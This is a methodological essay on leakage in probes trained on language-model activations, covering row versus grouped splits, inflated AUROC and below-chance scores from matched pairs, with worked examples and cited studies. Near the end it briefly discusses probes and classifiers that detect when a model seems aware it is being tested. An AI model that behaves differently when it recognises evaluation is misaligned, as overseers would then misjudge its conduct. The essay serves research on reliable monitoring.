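The last check comes from ecology, where researchers plot the number of species found against the number of sites visited. If the curve is still rising at the end, more sites would probably reveal more species. For activation clusters, the documents take the place of sites. Refitting k-means at each step would be useless, since it always returns k, so the analyst fits it once and counts how many of the k appear in t random documents. With K documents in total, and D_c of them containing activation cluster c, the expected number is:

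S(t) = Σ_c [1 − C(K − D_c, t) / C(K, t)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. In the example, the curve runs 2.8, 3.4, 3.8, 4 and 4, so it seems to level off after four letters. But the leveling off depends on the single time of day in the parcel letter. If a letter must have at least two tokens from an activation cluster to count as containing it, the curve runs 2.6, 3.1, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, and is still rising at the end.

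This curve can never show kinds that are missing from the whole dataset, because the k centroids are fixed in advance. An algorithm that adds regions as it processes activations avoids this limit. Rumbelow's method stops when a batch of 16,384 activations produces no new region. This rule is similar to a discovery curve, but it counts activations instead of documents. Each batch comes from only 128 pieces of text, each 128 tokens long. Even if 2.3% of such pieces produced a new region, 5% of batches would produce none. The method also checks after every batch, so it has many chances to stop too early.

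Rumbelow tested stability by shuffling the order of the text five times. A score based on a region's size and coherence predicted fairly well which regions would reappear. Size is again the number of activations, so a region with 500 tokens from one letter could score as high as one with tokens from 500 letters.

No published study appears to have varied the number of tokens per document, kept the total constant and recounted the activation clusters. Thompson and Mimno's collections of Supreme Court opinions and product reviews happen to come close to this comparison. Each contains roughly ten million tokens, but the opinions average about 2,000 tokens and the reviews about 94. However, the collections also differ in subject and style, and the researchers fixed the number of clusters at 50, 100 or 500. A direct test would compare two samples of 100,000 tokens from one collection, one drawn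 from 200 documents and the other from 10,000, using an algorithm that determines the number of clusters from the data.

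## How shared questions, people and problems inflate probe accuracy

Unlike a clustering algorithm such as k-means, a probe is trained on labels. If the rows in a group tend to share a label, the probe can learn to identify the group and predict that label. This raises test accuracy under a row split, which divides rows at random and so can put the same group in both the training and test sets. A grouped split prevents this by keeping each group entirely in one set. In several recent studies, the choice of split changed AUROC by more than ten points or reversed the result of a comparison.

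### How a probe recalls a label

Suppose a researcher asks a language model 100 questions, collects ten answers to each, and trains a probe to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. Half the questions are easy, and the model gets nine of ten answers right on each. The other half are hard, and it gets one of ten right on each. Now imagine a probe that only recognizes questions from its training data and cannot judge the answers. It gives every answer to an easy question the same high score and every answer to a hard question the same low score.

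Under a row split, nearly every test answer belongs to a question that is also in the training set. About 90% of the right answers come from easy questions, and 90% of the wrong answers come from hard ones. A random right answer therefore scores higher than a random wrong one 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and ties with it 18% of the time. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09, or 0.90. Under a grouped split, none of the test questions are in the training set, and the probe's AUROC is 0.5.

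A linear probe can easily recognize a question from the activations for its answer, because those activations depend on all earlier tokens, including the question. The probe also has enough parameters to memorize a label for each question. Each Llama-3.1-8B activation has 4,096 numbers, while a study may use only a few hundred questions. If the average activations for these questions are linearly independent, some linear probe can fit any set of labels for them, even random ones.

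Recognizing a group helps a probe only if the group predicts the label. If the model got five of ten answers right on every question, recognizing the question would not help. In matched pairs with opposite labels, recognizing the pair can push the probe's score below chance. The gain is greatest when all the rows in a group have the same label, as the 500 tokens of the ferry letter do when the label is "complaint".

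*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes three broad kinds of leakage. Researchers may fail to separate training data from test data, give the model information it could not legitimately have, or test it on data that do not match the scientific claim. The third kind includes groups shared between the training and test sets, which make the samples nonindependent. In a typical case, researchers train and test a medical model on different images of the same patients but claim that it works for new patients.

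Whether a row split causes leakage therefore depends on the claim being tested. A row split would be acceptable for a probe that will only check new answers to the same 100 questions. But most studies claim that a probe detects wrong answers in general, and testing that claim requires questions that were not in the training data.

### How often a row split divides a group

Suppose each row goes into training with probability p, and a group has m rows. The group stays on one side only if all its rows go into training or all go into the test set, so the chance that it ends up on both sides is:

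1 − p^m − (1 − p)^m

If each question has ten answers and the answers are split 75/25 at random, about 94.4% of questions should have answers on both sides of the split (1 − 0.75^10 − 0.25^10 ≈ 0.944). In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) counted the overlap in data of this kind and found that 92.6% to 95.7% of questions had answers on both sides.

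An individual test row is even more likely to have another row from its group in the training set. It has none there only if the other m − 1 rows also go into the test set, so the chance that it has at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^(m − 1). The table gives both quantities for a 75/25 split.

| Rows per group | Groups on both sides | Test rows with a relative in training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 75% |
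| 4 | 68% | 98% |
| 10 | 94% | more than 99.99% |
| 500 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

Small groups therefore don't prevent overlap between training and test data. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset with four attempts at nearly every problem and, for a comparison, put 70% of the attempts in training. The formula predicts that 97.3% of the remaining attempts would share a problem with a training attempt, and 97.6% did.

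These formulas measure how often a probe could recall a label, but not how much that raises its accuracy. Readers usually can't tell which split a paper used from the sizes of the training and test sets, since both splits give nearly the same sizes. They need the paper to state the unit of the split, or they have to check the code.

### Building a grouped split

A grouped split takes five steps:

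1. Name the unit that generated the rows, such as the question, person or problem, and record it for every row.
2. Merge near-duplicates, so that two copies of one question do not count as two groups.
3. Assign whole groups at random to training or test. In cross-validation, assign each group to a single fold.
4. Make every other choice using only the training groups. This includes scaling the activations, selecting a layer and setting the penalty that limits the probe's complexity.
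5. Count the groups that have rows on both sides. The count must be zero.

The right unit for splitting a dataset is often broader than the prompt. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations encode grammatical number, using prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". Each prompt was different, but many contained the same nouns, so the researchers kept prompts that shared a noun in the same fold. In tasks about people, they did the same for prompts that shared a pair of names. If a question mentions two people who also appear separately in other questions, all the questions that mention either person belong in one group.

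To handle near-duplicates, Sharma and colleagues merged repeated questions in one of their datasets. Subhnil and colleagues checked their 35,854 problems against several standard benchmarks, ignoring spacing and capitalization, and found no matches. They point out that this check does not detect paraphrases. A more thorough check would also compare what the questions mean, for example by searching for pairs with very similar activations and reading them.

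Choosing a layer or penalty by cross-validation means splitting the training data further, and these splits must also keep groups together. Otherwise, cross-validation will tend to choose the settings that are best for memorizing groups. The final test score would still be unbiased because the test groups are new, but the probe would be poorly chosen. If the researcher instead compares layers on the test groups and reports the best one, the score will be too high even though no group appears in both the training and test data.

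### Answers to the same question

Sharma and colleagues provide the most complete comparison of the two splits. They studied probes that detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. They put questions from four datasets to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, sampled ten answers to each, and labeled the answers by automatically comparing them with reference answers. They then trained three detectors:

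- HARP reduces the final-layer activation of each token to 256 numbers, scores every token with a small neural network and uses the highest score.
- ACT-ViT arranges the activations in a grid of layers and token positions, shrinks the grid to a fixed size and classifies it much as an image classifier would.
- LOTUS, their own method, summarizes the highest and lowest activations across an answer's tokens in nine layers, compresses the summary to 896 numbers and classifies it with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

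The published code for HARP splits answers at random, and the code for ACT-ViT does something similar. Sharma and colleagues tested all three detectors with both a row split and a split grouped by question, keeping the answers, labels and training procedure the same. The table shows how many points higher the AUROC (on a scale from 0 to 100) was under the row split, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Dataset | Questions | HARP | LOTUS | ACT-ViT |
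|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | TyDiQA-GP | 440 | 11.9 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen | TruthfulQA | 817 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen | NQ-Open | 3,610 | 13.3 | 11.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen | TriviaQA | 9,960 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama | TyDiQA-GP | 440 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Llama | TruthfulQA | 817 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama | NQ-Open | 3,610 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Llama | TriviaQA | 9,960 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 1.9 |

The row split gave a higher score in all 24 cases. The average gain was 8.0 points for HARP, 6.4 for LOTUS and 3.0 for ACT-ViT, so the row split also skewed comparisons between detectors.

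On TyDiQA-GP with Qwen, the grouped split reversed the ranking of HARP and ACT-ViT. HARP led 91.75 to 86.81 under the row split but trailed 79.90 to 82.82 under the grouped split. The grouped scores had standard deviations across runs of 2.9 points for HARP and 1.5 for ACT-ViT, so they are only modest evidence that ACT-ViT is better. But they do show that HARP's five-point lead depended on training and test rows sharing questions. The ranking also reversed with Llama, where HARP went from 0.9 points ahead to 4.4 behind.

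The row split would also have overstated LOTUS's advantage over ACT-ViT. On NQ-Open with Qwen, LOTUS led by 8.2 points under the row split and only 0.2 under the grouped split. On TriviaQA with Qwen, it was slightly ahead under the row split but slightly behind under the grouped split.

The problem also affects published results. HARP's original AUROC for Qwen on NQ-Open was 84.0. Sharma and colleagues ran the published code on their own answers and got a fairly close 81.0, but the score fell to 67.7 when they switched to the grouped split.

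Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains to information about the question, but the study's design may also have contributed. They generated the ten answers by beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations and often returns answers with nearly the same wording. A row split may therefore put almost identical answers, with the same label, in both the training and test sets.

The other detail is that Sharma and colleagues trained detectors only on questions that the model answered correctly at least once, and put all the others in the test set. If they did the same under the row split, as the similar sizes of the datasets suggest, every question familiar from training would be one that the model sometimes got right. A probe could then do better than chance just by distinguishing familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Splitting by question prevents both effects, as long as different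 questions do not have nearly identical answers.

With Qwen, all three detectors gained least on TriviaQA, by far the largest dataset. This may be because thousands of questions are harder to memorize than a few hundred, but the pattern is much less clear with Llama, and the datasets differ in other ways.

### Separating hard questions from wrong answers

A grouped split prevents a probe from recalling particular questions, but the probe can still learn what hard questions have in common. In the example of 100 questions, a probe that recognized hard questions in general would reach an AUROC of 0.90 even on new questions, without being able to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Such a probe could help decide when to look something up, but it couldn't help choose the best of ten answers to one question.

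Sharma and colleagues therefore also report a within-question AUROC, which only compares answers to the same question. For a probe that gives higher scores to answers it considers right, the formula is:

AUROC_within = (1/N) × Σ_i Σ_r Σ_w [1 if s_r > s_w, ½ if s_r = s_w, 0 otherwise]

- i runs through the questions that have at least one right and one wrong answer.
- r and w run through the right and wrong answers to question i.
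- s_r and s_w are the probe's scores for these answers.
- N is the total number of pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

A probe that gives every answer to a question the same score gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within that question. The ordinary AUROC pools all the answers, so it hardly reflects whether a probe can tell right from wrong answers to the same question. In the example, 500 right and 500 wrong answers form 250,000 right-wrong pairs. Each of the 100 questions contributes only nine pairs of its own, or 900 in total, so 99.6% of the comparisons are between answers to different questions.

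On TruthfulQA with Qwen, under the grouped split, HARP scored 77.5 on the ordinary measure and 67.8 within questions, ACT-ViT scored 85.4 and 78.5, and LOTUS scored 87.8 and 82.1. All three could therefore distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, but differences between questions contributed more to HARP's ordinary score than to the other two. On TyDiQA-GP with Qwen, ACT-ViT and LOTUS scored similarly on both measures, and HARP scored slightly higher within questions (82.7) than on the ordinary measure (79.9).

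The within-question AUROC is less precise because it leaves out every question with only right or only wrong answers. On TruthfulQA with Llama, HARP's score had a standard deviation of eight points across runs. The formula also gives more weight to questions with a more even mix of right and wrong answers, since five right and five wrong answers form 25 pairs, while nine right and one wrong form 9. An analyst who wants every question to count equally can calculate the score for each question and average the results.

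This measure does not replace a grouped split. If a row split puts nearly identical answers on both sides, a probe can memorize the labels of individual answers and still score well within questions. The two methods serve different purposes, and Sharma and colleagues use them together.

### Questions about the same person

In some datasets, splitting by question still leaves the same people in both the training and test sets. In ScientistQA, a language model must choose between two scientists using clues such as awards and education, and several questions involve the same person. Each question appears only once, so splitting by question is the same as splitting by row. The count of shared questions would be zero, even though most test questions would involve a person from the training data.

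In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to predict whether the model had chosen the right scientist. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used 1,077 questions for which the model had shown it knew the relevant facts. These questions formed 335 groups by person, with about three questions each. If every group had exactly three questions and a random 80% of all questions went into training, 96% of the test questions would share a person with the training data.

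One detector, a probe on middle-layer activations, had an AUROC of 0.730 when the data was split by person and 0.904 when it was split by row. On the full dataset, which includes facts the model may not know, splitting by row instead of by person raised the AUROC from 0.646 to 0.810.

The two sets of scores were also calculated differently. The grouped scores came from five-fold cross-validation, in which every question serves once as test data, while the row-split scores were averaged over six random splits. Both procedures train on about 80% of the questions, so this difference probably explains little of the gap, but Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the split.

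Tong and colleagues also present a wider table, where the probe is a small neural network. The corresponding scores for Llama are 0.765 and 0.904, so the row split adds about 14 points instead of 17. For the Mistral and Qwen models, it adds 15 to 22 points with the same kind of probe. However, they say they did not complete the audit for those two models, so the Llama results are the most reliable.

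The row split also made a large difference between methods look small. Tong and colleagues' own detector removes influential words from the question, measures how the model's preference between the two scientists changes, and combines these measurements with activations. In the same table, it scored 0.908 under the grouped split and 0.917 under the row split. Its lead over the probe on activations was 14 points under the grouped split but only about one point under the row split.

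If the activation probe had learned patterns tied to particular scientists, it should also do poorly on subjects other than scientists. In a separate test, Tong and colleagues trained both detectors on ScientistQA and applied them without changes to 849 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The activation probe scored 0.677, and the detector based on removing words scored 0.931. The probe's lower score fits this explanation but does not prove it, because a new subject can lower a probe's score for other reasons too.

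### Attempts at the same problem

An overall score can hide the effect of leakage on a more specific finding. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working on a problem, would end in the right answer. They used 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

They then asked which kinds of failure the probe overlooked. From many points in each wrong trace, they had the model continue several times and measured how often it still reached the right answer. This let them distinguish three kinds of failure:

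- In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeds, even when starting from the beginning.
- In a single-step failure, success remains possible until one step, after which the model almost never recovers.
- In a near miss, success remains possible throughout, but the trace still ends in a wrong answer.

A failure counted as missed if the probe gave a wrong trace at least a 50% chance of being right. When Subhnil and colleagues split the smaller model's traces by row, so that traces for the same problem could fall on both sides of the split, the probe missed 74.2% of single-step failures and 71.7% of capability gaps. When they kept all the traces for each problem on the same side, the difference was −0.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 1.2. That interval excludes the row split's 2.5-point difference, which could have led a reader to conclude that single-step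 failures were harder to detect.

The split also affected the comparison between single-step failures and near misses. Subhnil and colleagues adjusted for trace length and difficulty, among other things, and had decided in advance to count only a difference above 8 percentage points as an effect. For the smaller model, the probe's miss rate was 8.5 points higher for single-step failures than for near misses under the row split, but only 3.7 points higher under the grouped split. For the larger model, the difference was well above the threshold under both splits.

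The probe's overall AUROC barely reflected these changes. For the smaller model, it was 0.8165 under the row split and 0.814 under the grouped split. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks all traces, right and wrong, while the miss rates depend on a fixed cutoff and on the scores within particular kinds of failure. Other results can therefore change with the split even when AUROC stays nearly the same.

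Groups can also span datasets that researchers collected for different purposes. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe to find the step at which a trace became impossible to recover. They trained it on traces from a large collection and tested it on a smaller set of 818 single-step failures, but 815 of those were also in the large collection. In each run, the probe had been trained on about two thirds of them.

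When tested on all 818 traces, this probe did better than a probe trained only on final answers. On problems held out from its training, it had a clear advantage in only one of five runs when both probes used activations alone. This may partly be because each of these tests included only 205 to 242 traces, which makes a real advantage harder to detect. The other probe's training data were not on record, so they may also have overlapped with the test data. A count of shared groups should therefore cover every dataset used to build a probe, not just the two sides of the last split.

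### Variants of the same word

Researchers who study how models represent grammar ran into this problem earlier. They often train probes to predict a word's part of speech, and the same word usually has the same label wherever it appears. A probe can therefore label "ferry" correctly by identifying the word and applying a memorized label, even if the activation contains no general representation of nouns. Here the group is the word, and its rows are spread over many documents, so a split by document can still put the same word in both the training and test sets.

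Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with a control task. The researcher gives each word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word appears, and trains the probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can only do well by memorizing words. Rosa and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, objected that random labels change the task. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns when they can, so a probe that memorizes random labels may not need to memorize real ones.

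Rosa and colleagues instead measured memorization with the real labels. They randomly split the training sentences into two halves and trained the probe on only one. Then, in separate test sentences, they compared the probe's accuracy on words that had appeared only in the half used for training with its accuracy on words that had appeared only in the other half. Because the split was random, the two sets of words were otherwise comparable. Comparing words from the training data with new words would have been unfair, since new words tend to be rare.

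They applied this method to a system that translates Czech into English. For word vectors that ignore context, familiar words had a 24-percentage-point advantage when a linear probe was trained on 50 sentences, and a 5-point advantage when it was trained on 30,000. For activations that depend on the whole sentence, the advantage never exceeded 5 points, and it disappeared when a linear probe was trained on 30,000 sentences. With a more powerful probe trained on the same data, familiar words still had a 1.6-point advantage.

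The method provides little evidence about common words. A word is absent from the half used for training only if every training sentence containing it is in the other half. For a word in n sentences, the probability of this is about (1/2)^n, or 0.1% for ten sentences. Rosa and colleagues regard this as a weakness for words of medium frequency, but argue that a model may reasonably treat the most common words as special cases.

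Splitting the data by word can still leave related words in both the training and test sets. A study by He and colleagues examined how a model's readout develops during training. The readout is a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, which the model uses to calculate how likely each token is to come next. The researchers trained probes on two thirds of these vectors and tested them on the rest to see whether they could predict a word's category in WordNet, a dictionary database with categories such as animals.

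Each token has only one vector, so no token can be in both the training and test sets. But "dog", "dogs" and "Dog" may be separate tokens with similar vectors and the same category. A probe that has learned the label for "dog" can apply it to "dogs" without learning anything about animals in general. To prevent this, a researcher can group tokens by lemma (a word's dictionary form) and keep all variants of a lemma in the same set.

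Shuffling the labels is a common check on probes, but the usual version cannot detect this kind of leakage. It shuffles labels row by row, so "dog" and "dogs" no longer share a label and recognizing the word stops being useful. Accuracy then falls to chance whether or not the probe relied on memorization with the original labels.

A better check is to give each group one random label, as a control task does for words, and then split the data the same way the real study did. Under a grouped split, the probe should score close to chance. Under a row split, any score clearly above chance comes from recognizing groups. This shows how much the probe can memorize, but finding out how much memorization raised its score on the real task still requires comparing that task under both splits.

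## Matched pairs and probe scores below chance

Leakage can also lower a probe's score in datasets of matched pairs, where two nearly identical texts carry opposite labels. If a row split puts one text in the training set and its partner in the test set, a probe that has memorized the first text wrongly gives the second the same label. Accuracy can then fall far below 50%, and at least one study reported such a score as a discovery about the model.

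### How a partner misleads a classifier

Suppose a researcher collects a polite and a rude reply to each of three letters and wants to classify the replies by politeness. The table gives an invented activation for each reply, consisting of two numbers. The first number reflects the subject of the letter, and the second is 1 for a polite reply and 0 for a rude one.

| Letter | Polite reply | Rude reply |
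|---|---|---|
| Late ferry | (10, 1) | (10, 0) |
| Leaking rowing boat | (20, 1) | (20, 0) |
| Broken toaster | (30, 1) | (30, 0) |

A nearest-neighbor classifier gives each test row the label of the closest training row. If the researcher holds out only the polite ferry reply, the closest row is the rude ferry reply, at a distance of 1, so the classifier labels it "rude". The same thing happens with each of the other five replies, and accuracy is 0%. If the researcher holds out both ferry replies, the closest row to the polite one is the polite rowing boat reply, at a distance of 10, while the rude rowing boat reply is at 10.05. The classifier now labels it "polite", and accuracy on the same data rises to 100%.

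When a share p of the rows goes into training at random, a share p of the test rows have their partner there. If the classifier gets all of those wrong and a share a of the others right, its accuracy is:

accuracy = (1 − p) × a

With a 75/25 split and no real signal (a = 0.5), this gives 12.5%.

A linear probe can make the same mistake. Its score for a reply is the sum of two parts. One part, c, comes from what the two replies in a pair share, such as the subject. The other, d, comes from a general difference between polite and rude replies. Training pushes both parts toward the right label, so a training row scores c + d in favor of its label. Its partner has the same shared part but the opposite label, so it scores d − c in favor of its own label. The probe gets the partner right only if d is larger than c. With a few hundred pairs, thousands of dimensions and a weak general signal, c can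 easily be larger.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, also measures this dependence. Every pair has the same average label, so MSB is zero and the estimate of ρ for the label is −1/(m − 1), which is −1 for groups of two. One label in a pair therefore determines the other, just as it would if the two labels were always the same.

### Kirin's preference study

The same kind of split produced one score far too high and another far too low in Kirin (2026), *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States*. Kirin asked whether a language model's activations show which of two replies people prefer. The model, Ouro, is a 2.6-billion-parameter looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times (here four) on each token. The data came from HH-RLHF, a collection of paired conversations that differ only in the final reply, each pair labeled with the reply an annotator preferred.

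The first version, from April 2026, used two linear probes. The relational probe took the difference between the activations for the two replies as input, while the single-reply probe used the activations for one reply to predict whether it was preferred. The relational probe scored 84.5% and the single-reply probe 21.75%. Kirin concluded that the model encodes preference mainly as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each reply, and treated the single-reply probe's below-chance score as the central finding.

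Both scores came from splitting the data by row. For the relational probe, each pair supplied two rows, the difference Δ and its negation −Δ, with opposite labels. A linear probe with weights w and no constant term gives them opposite scores:

w · (−Δ) = −(w · Δ)

If the probe gets Δ right in training, it automatically gets −Δ right in the test. Memorization helped here because the input changed sign along with the label. This symmetry made the leak as effective as possible, although Kirin had cited it as a safeguard.

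For the single-reply probe, 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. Each partner had the opposite label but nearly the same text, so memorizing the training replies lowered the probe's test accuracy. If the probe was right on about 55% of the other test replies, it must have been right on only about 10% of those with a partner in the training set.

Kirin published corrections in July 2026 and revised them in a third version. The table tracks the results of the two probes and of a small neural network that compares two replies.

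| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Error in version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational probe | 84.5% | 56.5% | 60.6% (61.5% on the last loop) | Leakage |
| Single-reply probe | 21.75% | 54.2% | 54.3% (54.9% on the last loop) | Leakage |
| Neural network | 95.2% | 63.9% | 64.7% | Reply order |

The original 63-point gap between the probes was also measured across two different tasks. The relational probe chose between two replies to the same conversation, while the single-reply probe classified each reply without seeing the other. In the third version, Kirin used the single-reply probe's scores to rank the two replies in each pair. On the last loop, this ordered 60.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 61.5% for the relational probe. That difference could be due to chance. On all four loops together, the relational probe led by 1.3 points.

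The second version still claimed that the relational probe was about two points better. The third concludes only that a probe can weakly predict preference from the activations. The corrected results provide no evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison, but they do not rule it out.

### Reply order and truncation

Two other errors in Kirin's study were unrelated to leakage. The neural network's training and test pairs were separate, but the test always presented the preferred reply first, and the network had learned to give the first reply a constant bonus. In the third version, it scored 94.9% when the preferred reply came first and 19.2% when it came second. Its accuracy was 64.7% when a pair counted as correct only if the preferred reply won on average over both orders. No change to the split would have corrected these errors, and scoring both orders would not have revealed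 the leak in the probes.

Truncation explains why the relational probe's score rose again between versions 2 and 3. The researcher had cut each text to 384 tokens by removing the end, which is the only part where the two conversations in a pair differ. This left 649 of the 8,000 test pairs identical, including 34 whose full texts were already the same. The difference between their activations was exactly zero, and the scoring rule counted each tie as an error. Giving ties half credit raises the score from 56.5% to 60.6%.

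Truncation hardly affected the accuracy of the single-reply probe. The probe makes the same prediction for two identical replies, but their labels are opposite, so exactly one prediction is right and the pair already counted as half right.

Leakage and the bias toward the first reply also inflated results in earlier versions of a companion paper on the same model, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026). The current version keeps all answers to a question on the same side of the split and checks this in code.

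### Choosing a layer from leaky scores

Yen's *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (August 2026) reported a similar leak in a probe trained on NQ-Swap. This dataset replaces the answer in a passage with another of the same type, such as a different person, so that the passage contradicts what a language model learned in training. Yen's data included each example with and without the conflict, for a total of 852 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probe's accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 under a row split and 0.56 when Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split.

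Researchers often choose a layer by comparing accuracy on held-out data. Under a row split with matched pairs, that accuracy reflects both how well a layer separates the labels and how much the probe relies on recognizing pairs. The layer with the highest score may be one where memorization lowers accuracy less. Yen therefore concludes that researchers cannot use accuracy under such a split to choose a layer.

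Yen wanted to use the probe on a different task. When a language model splits a biography into separate claims, it sometimes replaces a deliberately altered year with the year it memorized. The probe had to distinguish these claims from claims that copied the altered year. Its AUROC was only 0.63 at layer 20, which the row split had selected, and 0.98 at layer 28.

Correcting the split would not have led Yen to layer 28, however, because accuracy on NQ-Swap, averaged over 20 splits by example, was 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. A grouped split validly measures performance on new NQ-Swap examples, but the best layer for those examples may not be the best for another task. Even the 0.98 is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. At layer 28, 95% of randomly chosen directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91 on the same comparison. After correction for testing 21 layers, whether the probe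 significantly outperformed them depended on how Yen drew the random directions.

### Balanced datasets without matched pairs

A matched pair is the smallest case of a general problem with balanced data. The problem came up in a 2024 forum exchange about whether language models represent the XOR of unrelated features. XOR is true when exactly one of two things is true, for example when a statement starts with "Alice:" or contains "not", but not both. The exchange used statements from two datasets that Marks and Tegmark (2023) introduced in *The Geometry of Truth*. The "cities" dataset contains statements such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", and "neg_cities" contains the same statements with "not" inserted.

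As a control, the researcher who started the exchange shuffled the weights of Llama-2-13B to destroy what the model had learned, then trained probes on 80% of each dataset. Some probes scored below 50% on the remaining 20%. A commenter asked how this was possible, since a probe that finds only noise should still be right about half the time.

The researcher suggested that the probe had learned accidental patterns in the training data, such as a link between "India" and true statements. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If all five true ones and three false ones go into training, the two left for the test are both false. A probe that has learned to associate India with truth gets both wrong. Because the total is fixed, any surplus of true statements in training leaves a shortage in the test set. After further questions, the researcher realized that the 80/20 split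 had made the training and test data dependent, and said that people use such splits on small datasets all the time.

For ten balanced statements, ρ for the label is −1/9, so the dependence is much weaker than in a matched pair. But the statements also came in pairs, each made up of a statement and its negation, with opposite truth values. If the researcher drew the two 80% samples separately, about 80% of the test statements had their negation in training. The researcher later repeated the experiment with 10,000 unpaired texts, but this changed both the dataset's size and the pairing, so it could not show which had caused the low scores.

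In the extreme case, the whole dataset is one balanced group. Suppose 50 of 100 rows are positive and the researcher holds out one row at a time. When the held-out row is positive, only 49 of the 99 training rows are positive, so a classifier that always predicts the more common training label predicts "negative". The reverse happens when the held-out row is negative, so the classifier is wrong on every row. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes the same effect for AUROC. A predictor that ignores the features and returns the negative of the average training label ranks the held-out rows perfectly, even when the labels are random.

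A grouped split does not always prevent such effects. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from brain imaging with four runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. The condition does not affect the measurement, which is always 10 for the first trial in a run and 20 for the second. Two runs use the order AB and two use BA, so A and B have the same average overall.

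Now the researcher holds out one whole AB run, in which A measures 10 and B measures 20. In the other three runs, A measures 10, 20 and 20, and B measures 20, 10 and 10. A classifier trained on those three runs associates high values with A and low values with B, so it gets both held-out trials wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, so accuracy is 0%. If the researcher instead holds out one AB run and one BA run together, the order stays balanced in both the training and test data, and accuracy returns to 50%.

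### Interpreting a score below chance

A score far below 50% means the probe's output contains information about the test labels, with the sign reversed. Reversing every prediction of Kirin's single-reply probe would give 78.25% accuracy, above the 72% to 75% that Kirin cites for models trained end to end to predict preferences on this dataset. A small probe on a frozen model is unlikely to extract that much information about preference, and the training labels of the test replies' partners are a much simpler source. Accuracy well below chance is therefore a reason to check the split before drawing conclusions about the model.

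The first check is to count the groups with rows on both sides of the split and repeat the test with a grouped split. Görgen and colleagues also recommend running the same analysis on the study's design variables instead of the real data. In their example, replacing each measurement with the trial's position in the run again gives 0%, so trial order is the likely cause. For matched pairs, a researcher could replace each activation with a code for its pair. The code contains no information about the model, so a score far from 50% must come from the split.

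If the score is still low after these checks, the model may be the cause. Marks and Tegmark found that in early layers of Llama-2-13B, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two city datasets. They suggest that a model may represent how closely two words are associated. A close association would go with truth in "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in its negation. A probe trained on one dataset could therefore score below chance on the other without any leakage. To test this, a researcher would have to use different cities in the training and test sets, because otherwise every test statement would have its opposite-label partner in the training set.

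Low scores can also arise by chance or from the structure of the data. After correcting the split, Yen still found an AUROC of 0.22 at layer 8 when applying the NQ-Swap probe to claims from biographies, but random directions often scored as low. *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) presents three artificial datasets on which a simple classifier got every row wrong when trained on all the others, although it scored above 50% on its training data.

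Conversely, a split can separate many pairs without an obvious effect on the score. *PRISM* (2026) examined the published data for a probe that detects when a model seems aware that it is being tested. In the released split, 676 of 1,370 test examples had their partner in the training set, and 194 of the 685 positive test examples also appeared there word for word. A classifier that only counted words scored 96.5% on a reconstruction of this split and 96.0% after the researchers removed duplicates and kept pairs together. They did not repeat the test with the probe, so the probe's score might change more.

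## Where grouping changed little, and what it cannot detect

Keeping groups together does not always change a probe's score much. In several studies, the difference was less than two percentage points, for reasons a researcher can partly predict from the data. A probe that does well under a grouped split can still rely on telltale words or on peculiarities of its texts' source, and researchers need other controls to detect this.

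### Studies with small effects

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examines whether language models depend on the reasoning they write down. Jia and Mu took correct solutions by the model Gemma-2-9B-IT, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model either ignored the error and continued correctly, corrected it openly, or followed it to a wrong answer. They trained probes to predict the outcome from activations around the altered step. Each question supplied up to 15 continuations, so splitting by row could put continuations of the same question in both the training and test sets. Splitting by question instead changed accuracy by less than 2 points on every task.

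However, the probes' advantage over guessing was also small. In the sample of 2,000 continuations, the model ignored the error about 67% of the time. The best three-way probe scored 75.3%, about 8 points more than a classifier that always predicts the model will ignore the error. If a row split added 2 points, leakage would account for a fifth of the apparent 10-point advantage.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined 400 prompts that researchers use to test whether a model's activations distinguish evaluations from real use. A classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.994 when Noël ignored repeated prompts and 0.993 when identical prompts stayed together. The set contained 395 distinct prompts, so there were very few duplicates to group.

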